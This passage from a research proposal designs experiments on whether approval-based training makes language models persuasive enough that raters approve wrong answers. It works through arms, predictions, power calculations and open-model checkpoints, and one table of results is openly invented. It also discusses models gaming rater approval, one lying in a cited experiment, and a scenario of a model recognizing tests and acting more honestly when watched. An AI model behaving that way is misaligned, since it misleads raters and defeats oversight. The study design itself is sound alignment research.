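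The questions need known answers that raters can't easily check in the time available. Some should ask for feedback on the rater's own work, such as their solution to a puzzle, because people are more likely to enjoy agreement about something they made. In a random half of the conversations, the model's input should also include what the rater believes, since the model can't adjust its answer to match a view it has no information about.

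After training, the researchers would randomly assign each new rater to one version. They would record approval, belief before and after, and correctness. They would also run an ordinary persuasion experiment on each version, because the usefulness of the score it produces is in doubt.

The researchers should report results separately for raters who started with the right answer and raters who already held the mistaken belief. When raters approve of a wrong answer, only those in the first group have changed their minds, and an average across all raters would hide that difference.

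The version trained on correctness will make fewer mistakes, and probably on harder questions, so comparing each version's own wrong answers would mean comparing different questions. The researchers could also tell every version to defend the same set of wrong answers, although a model may argue differently when it has been told what to say. It would be best to report both comparisons.

### What each side predicts

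All the predictions below are relative to the version that the researchers leave alone, for which neither side predicts any change.

| Training reward | The inference predicts | The objection predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The model becomes more persuasive, and people approve of more wrong answers, including people who started with the right one. | People approve of more wrong answers, mostly ones they already believed. Persuasiveness hardly changes, or falls. |
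| Attitude change | The model becomes more persuasive, and people approve of more wrong answers. | The model becomes more persuasive, but people approve of no more wrong answers than before, and perhaps fewer. |
| Correctness | Approval of wrong answers rises only if persuasiveness does. | The model may become more persuasive because it knows more, without any rise in approval of wrong answers. |

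The following invented results would embarrass the inference:

| Training reward | Change in persuasiveness (points) | Change in approval of wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | +1 | +15 |
| Attitude change | +5 | +3 |
| Correctness | +2 | −4 |

A developer who used persuasion scores to choose the safest of these three models would pick the one trained on approval, which is the least safe.

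The objection would be much weaker if persuasiveness and approval of wrong answers rose together in both the approval and attitude-change versions, especially if most of the extra approval came from people who had started with the right answer. It would be weaker still if this also happened when people asked for feedback on their own work, where approval depends less on belief than it does when they ask factual questions.

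Training on approval might also make the model more accurate without making people any more likely to approve of its wrong answers. This would count against the conclusion that approval will be gamed. The objection would still hold as a point about measurement, but there would be little gaming for a persuasion score to miss. This outcome is quite possible, since accuracy rose by 23 points in the corrected version of one experiment by Wen and colleagues.

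### How many people

The usual formula for comparing two groups gives the number of people needed in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). For a difference of 0.2, the formula gives about 390 people per version, or about 1,570 for all four. If people give a yes-or-no verdict and about half approve, 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points.

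In practice, the study would need more people than that:

- Comparing every pair of versions, with a correction for making six comparisons, takes about 600 per version.
- Only raters who see a wrong answer help to measure approval of wrong answers. If a model is right half the time and each person rates one answer, the number doubles.
- Checking whether the effect differs by 0.2 between people who started out right and people who started out wrong takes about four times as many as the basic comparison.

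So the study would probably need several thousand people, which is affordable. But researchers who assume too large a value for *d* may recruit too few people to detect the actual difference. Dalmiere and colleagues, who tested a model's persuasiveness after successive stages of training, expected a difference of 0.33, based on an earlier study of personalized persuasion, and calculated that they needed 731 people across five groups. The difference they found for preference training was 0.03, which would take about 17,000 people *per group* to detect reliably.

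### How many models

Recruiting more people doesn't solve the harder problem, which is the number of models. If the researchers train each version once, they have four models however many people rate them, and a difference between two of them might be an accident of one training run. To find out whether gains in persuasiveness predict gains in approval of wrong answers, they need a correlation across many models. The number required is roughly:

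n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

| True correlation (r) | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |
| 0.6 | about 19 |
| 0.8 | about 10 |

A study of the 19 models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* would be large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.6 but would often miss one of 0.5.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they ignore random error in each model's scores. If error reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to an apparent 0.4, the study would need about 47 models. Showing that a correlation is strong is also much harder than detecting it. With 29 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. With the same number of models, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.93 to meet the German standard for medical surrogates.

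Training each of the three rewarded versions ten times would produce 30 models, which is realistic if the models are small. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes 297 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, made by varying the order of the training stages and the mix of data in each. Researchers could similarly mix rewards, for example 70% approval and 30% correctness, to get a wider range of results. With 390 people per model, 30 models would need 11,700 people. This is small compared with the *Levers* experiments, in which people took part 76,977 times.

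Still, all 30 versions come from the same small model, so a correlation among them might not hold for a different starting model or for a model that a large company has trained by its own methods.

### Reanalysing the contest with debaters

Some of the work could start with existing data. Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data behind their results, including participants' ratings from 12,077 conversations in the first two experiments. They withheld most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their persuasive effects to train more persuasive models, but the public data include measurements taken from them.

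These data allow a rough test of Prentice's criterion for ratings. Making the AI write short, slow replies lowered its persuasiveness by 4.2 points and the rated strength of its arguments by about 11.8. If attitude change explained the whole drop in ratings, each point of attitude change would have to correspond to about 2.8 rating points. Analysts could check this among people who had the same kind of partner. A relationship that steep seems unlikely because, even if the two were perfectly correlated, ratings would have to vary nearly three times as much from person to person as attitude change does.

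The 275 human persuaders in those two experiments probably differed too little to make up for the shortage of models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true persuasiveness of people within the same group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. People averaged just 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, so most of the apparent differences between individuals would be noise. The AI models differed more, but there were only six across all the experiments.

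Reanalyzing these data could show whether persuasion predicts ratings, but not whether it predicts approval of wrong answers, because reanalysis can't supply an answer key for policy questions. Naveed and Fain could test that fairly easily by asking people to rate the same four assistants' answers to questions that have an answer key.

### Testing open models before and after training

Several developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Researchers could run the same persuasion experiment and the same test with known answers on the checkpoints from before and after approval-based training.

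The study would have a reasonable choice of models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists ten suitable sequences of checkpoints: seven from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, OLMo 3.1 and Tülu 3 families, two from Tülu 2, and one from Zephyr. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, tested seven, four of which are not on that list: SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model with checkpoints from every major stage, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used checkpoints of Apertus 1.5.

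That makes 16 sequences, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.65, but they are not all independent, because several come from the same developer and recipe. Not all of them involve human approval, either. For example, Zephyr learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4, and DeepSeekMath's last training stage was on mathematics.

The "before" copy should be the one saved after supervised fine-tuning, not the original model that only predicts text. Liu and colleagues had copies of each model play cooperation games with one another, and measured how much cooperation fell when the players could see more past rounds. It fell by about 1 percentage point for the original models, 8 after fine-tuning and 11 after preference or reward training. Anyone comparing only the first and last copies would have attributed the difference to the final stage, though most of it arose during fine-tuning. Laubrock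 likewise found, in two models with checkpoints from each stage, that their ability to judge whether a text was written by AI changed during fine-tuning.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade may offer the cleanest comparison. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RLHF was the first stage of reinforcement learning, before the stages with checkable rewards for mathematics and code. Any difference between the copies of the model saved just before and just after RLHF should therefore be due to RLHF alone.

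But NVIDIA had already removed some of the questions on which gaming was most likely. It left mathematics and competitive programming out of the RLHF stage because the reward model might be less reliable there than a program that checks answers. When it included mathematics in early experiments, the model's score on a mathematics test fell by 2%. The training data for the later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) included people's choices in Chatbot Arena, but NVIDIA also adjusted rewards for length and gave a bonus for good, concise answers. This may weaken one of the most likely links between approval and persuasion, the preference for long answers full of facts. Even if these models didn't become more persuasive, a model trained with a less careful recipe could.

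OLMo 3 comes closer to the four-arm study. Besides the models trained through the usual sequence of stages, it includes separate models trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning alone. Those trained on checkable rewards could roughly stand in for the version trained on correctness. Researchers would still have to train the attitude-change version themselves.

Testing these models would take about 22,000 people, more than one would expect from the ratings alone. The study would test 32 models, two copies from each of 16 sequences, and each model needs about 700 people to detect a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the gain the reward model gave open models in the *Levers* experiments.

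### What the study could not settle

The study's results would apply most directly to training of similar strength. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model turned from lying to persuasion when the researchers filtered out harmful conversations. Similarly, flattery might be the easiest way to win approval early in training, and persuasion might become important only once flattery stops increasing approval further. Researchers running the study could save copies of the model throughout each run and check whether the relationship between persuasiveness and approval changes, but they couldn't be sure that the trend would continue under much stronger training. Cholesterol predicted the effect of statins on heart disease but not that of hormone therapy, and a relationship found in the study may likewise not hold when training is far stronger.

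A small model also can't show what a much more capable one would do. Cotra's scenario involves a model that understands its raters' psychology and tries to look good to them. Such a model might recognize the study as a test and give unusually honest answers. Testing larger models would reduce the difference in ability, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

The study would also be limited to questions with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise count the mistakes that raters approved. But developers need human approval most for questions without known answers, such as whether a long-term plan is wise. Raters may be easier to mislead on those questions because they can never find out that they were wrong.
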